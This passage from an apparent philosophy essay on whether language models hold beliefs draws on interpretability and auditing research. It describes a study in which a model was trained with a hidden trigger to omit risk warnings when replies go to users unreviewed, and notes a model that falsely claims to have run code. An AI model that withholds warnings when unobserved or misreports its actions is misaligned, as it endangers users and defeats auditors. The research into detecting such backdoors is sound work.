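A doctor's belief that a patient needs an ambulance shouldn't depend on whether the form has boxes to tick. But about seven in eight pairs of answers were both right or both wrong, and a dispositionalist can treat this much variation as minor imprecision in the dispositional profile. The variation matters more to anyone inferring a belief from a single prompt, because some of the same models would have seemed to believe something else about the same patient if the format had been different.

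### A model trained to leave out warnings

A researcher can test many prompts and still miss the important one. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3 8B to omit clear risks from its replies whenever its system prompt indicated that they would go to the user without review. With any other system prompt, it warned users as usual. They also trained a second version that always warned users.

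The researchers then tried ten ways of exposing the difference without the trigger, such as writing the beginning of a harmful reply for the model to continue, or presenting the model as a character other than an assistant. For each method, they collected 100 replies from each version and had another model judge them. The two versions showed the behaviour at rates the researchers couldn't tell apart.

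Nobody can give weight to a prompt they haven't thought of. In the earlier example, a tester who omitted the condition that nobody reviews the replies before the user reads them would have credited both versions with the same tendency to warn. That condition holds in most real conversations with chatbots.

Kane and colleagues found the difference by training both versions a little further on 450 examples of an assistant blatantly ignoring risks. The examples didn't include the trigger, and the training updated only a random 5% of the parameters. The version with the hidden behaviour began to ignore risks more broadly, and did so faster than the other. For most behaviours, updating 3 to 10% of the parameters separated the versions best, because neither version learned anything when too few were updated and both learned when too many were.

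They also applied the method to behaviour that nobody had planted on purpose. To compare behaviours, they divided how strongly a model showed one after limited training by how strongly it showed it after full training:

recovered share = score with a fraction *p* trained / score with everything trained

Earlier work found rare prompts that lead Qwen3.6 35B to claim it has run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the parameters trained, the recovered share for this behaviour was 0.64. It was 0.00 for two behaviours the earlier search hadn't found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

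A dispositionalist can use this result, since a readiness to learn a behaviour quickly is also a disposition. But this readiness is closer to Audi's disposition to believe than to belief itself, because the training changes the model being tested. An auditor also needs some idea of which behaviour to train on, and the researchers haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

The experiment does not show what the risk-omitting model believes when it omits a risk. Learning that nobody will review a reply gives it no reason to think the user is safer. It might register the danger and withhold the warning, or training might have taught it to process the user's message as harmless whenever the trigger is present. The replies fit both explanations. If researchers could find a pattern inside the model that indicates danger when the trigger is absent, they could check whether the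 same pattern occurs when the trigger is present. They could also check whether the model still keeps the dangerous drug out of a medication plan.

### Whether behaviour or internal evidence should decide

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it is "genuinely open" whether language models have stable dispositions to act. They are more confident that models have internal representations of the world. On action, they are impressed by coding agents, which divide a large task into steps, test their work and change their approach when a plan fails. A natural explanation is that the agents have beliefs about the code and want to meet the user's specification.

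Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate to attribute beliefs to these agents for three reasons. The agents' goals come from the user's prompt, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training produces tendencies that vary with the prompt rather than a clear order of priorities. The first reason seems the weakest, because an employee who carries out someone else's plan still has beliefs about how to do it. The third is more serious. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that it is a problem for representationalists too, since a representation that guides behaviour under one prompt but not another may not be playing the role of a belief.

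They still expect representationalists to have the easier task, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. Friedman and Duede disagree in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*. They argue that a probe can't tell belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls *acceptance*, treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For the length of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent. The lawyer will reason from that claim and keep it consistent with others, so acceptance could pass many of the tests for belief.

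Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede say that we have to watch behaviour while varying the evidence and the stakes to tell them apart. They add that probing has similar trouble with fragmented beliefs, since each context might bring out a different belief.

In the lithium case, a researcher could change the evidence by having the user say that they stopped taking lithium last year. The researcher could change the stakes by having the user say that a nurse will check the schedule before they take anything. A model that believes in the danger should drop the concern about lithium when given the new evidence. The nurse might make a warning less urgent, but the model should still say the combination is risky if someone asks.

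Internal methods can also vary the context, which is the best reply to Friedman and Duede. The study of replayed conversations applied the same measurement at several points and found a reversal that a single probe score would have missed. Behavioural testing can miss differences too, since the risk-omitting model and its control looked alike across a thousand replies each. A method that used the models' weights told them apart, although it still relied on judging replies.

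Friedman and Duede could answer that the two models differ in the relevant way only because one leaves out warnings under a certain prompt. Without that behaviour, nobody would describe the difference in the weights as a tendency to omit risks. This seems right, but it supports using behaviour to decide what an internal state is, and doesn't show that behaviour alone is enough to find it. Their proposal combines behavioural tests with tools for examining a model's internals, so they are closer to their opponents than the argument about probes suggests.

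### Comparing models fairly with people

People are inconsistent too, and we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that when a model succeeds at some tasks but fails at others that call for the same ability, we can conclude that it lacks the ability only if that is the best explanation of the failure. Models used to miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry", for instance, partly because they receive words as tokens rather than as individual letters.

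They give a human example that involves a belief. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the Ark was Noah's. The wording keeps them from noticing the mistake. A dispositionalist would say that they still believe it was Noah, because the failure is narrow and they would correct it as soon as someone pointed it out.

A fair comparison between models and people also has to match the conditions. Someone who has just told a customer that ibuprofen is risky will remember saying so and try not to contradict it, but a model in a new conversation has no record of its other answers. People might look less consistent if researchers could question them hundreds of times and erase their memory after each answer. The roles should match too, so we should compare a model playing the coach with a person the fitness company has hired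 to play him, not with a pharmacist giving advice at the counter.

But the comparison with people doesn't always favour the model. A pharmacist who knew about the interaction would very rarely write out a month of regular ibuprofen for a lithium patient without comment. A hired actor who knew about it would probably stop joking when a customer on lithium mentioned shaking hands. If the model keeps playing the coach, human inconsistency doesn't excuse it. People who slip on the Moses question are still credited with the right belief because psychologists can describe the kind of wording that causes the slip, and the belief shows up almost everywhere else. Before making the same allowance for a model, researchers would have to identify the prompts that suppress its warnings and find that it handles the danger correctly under most others.
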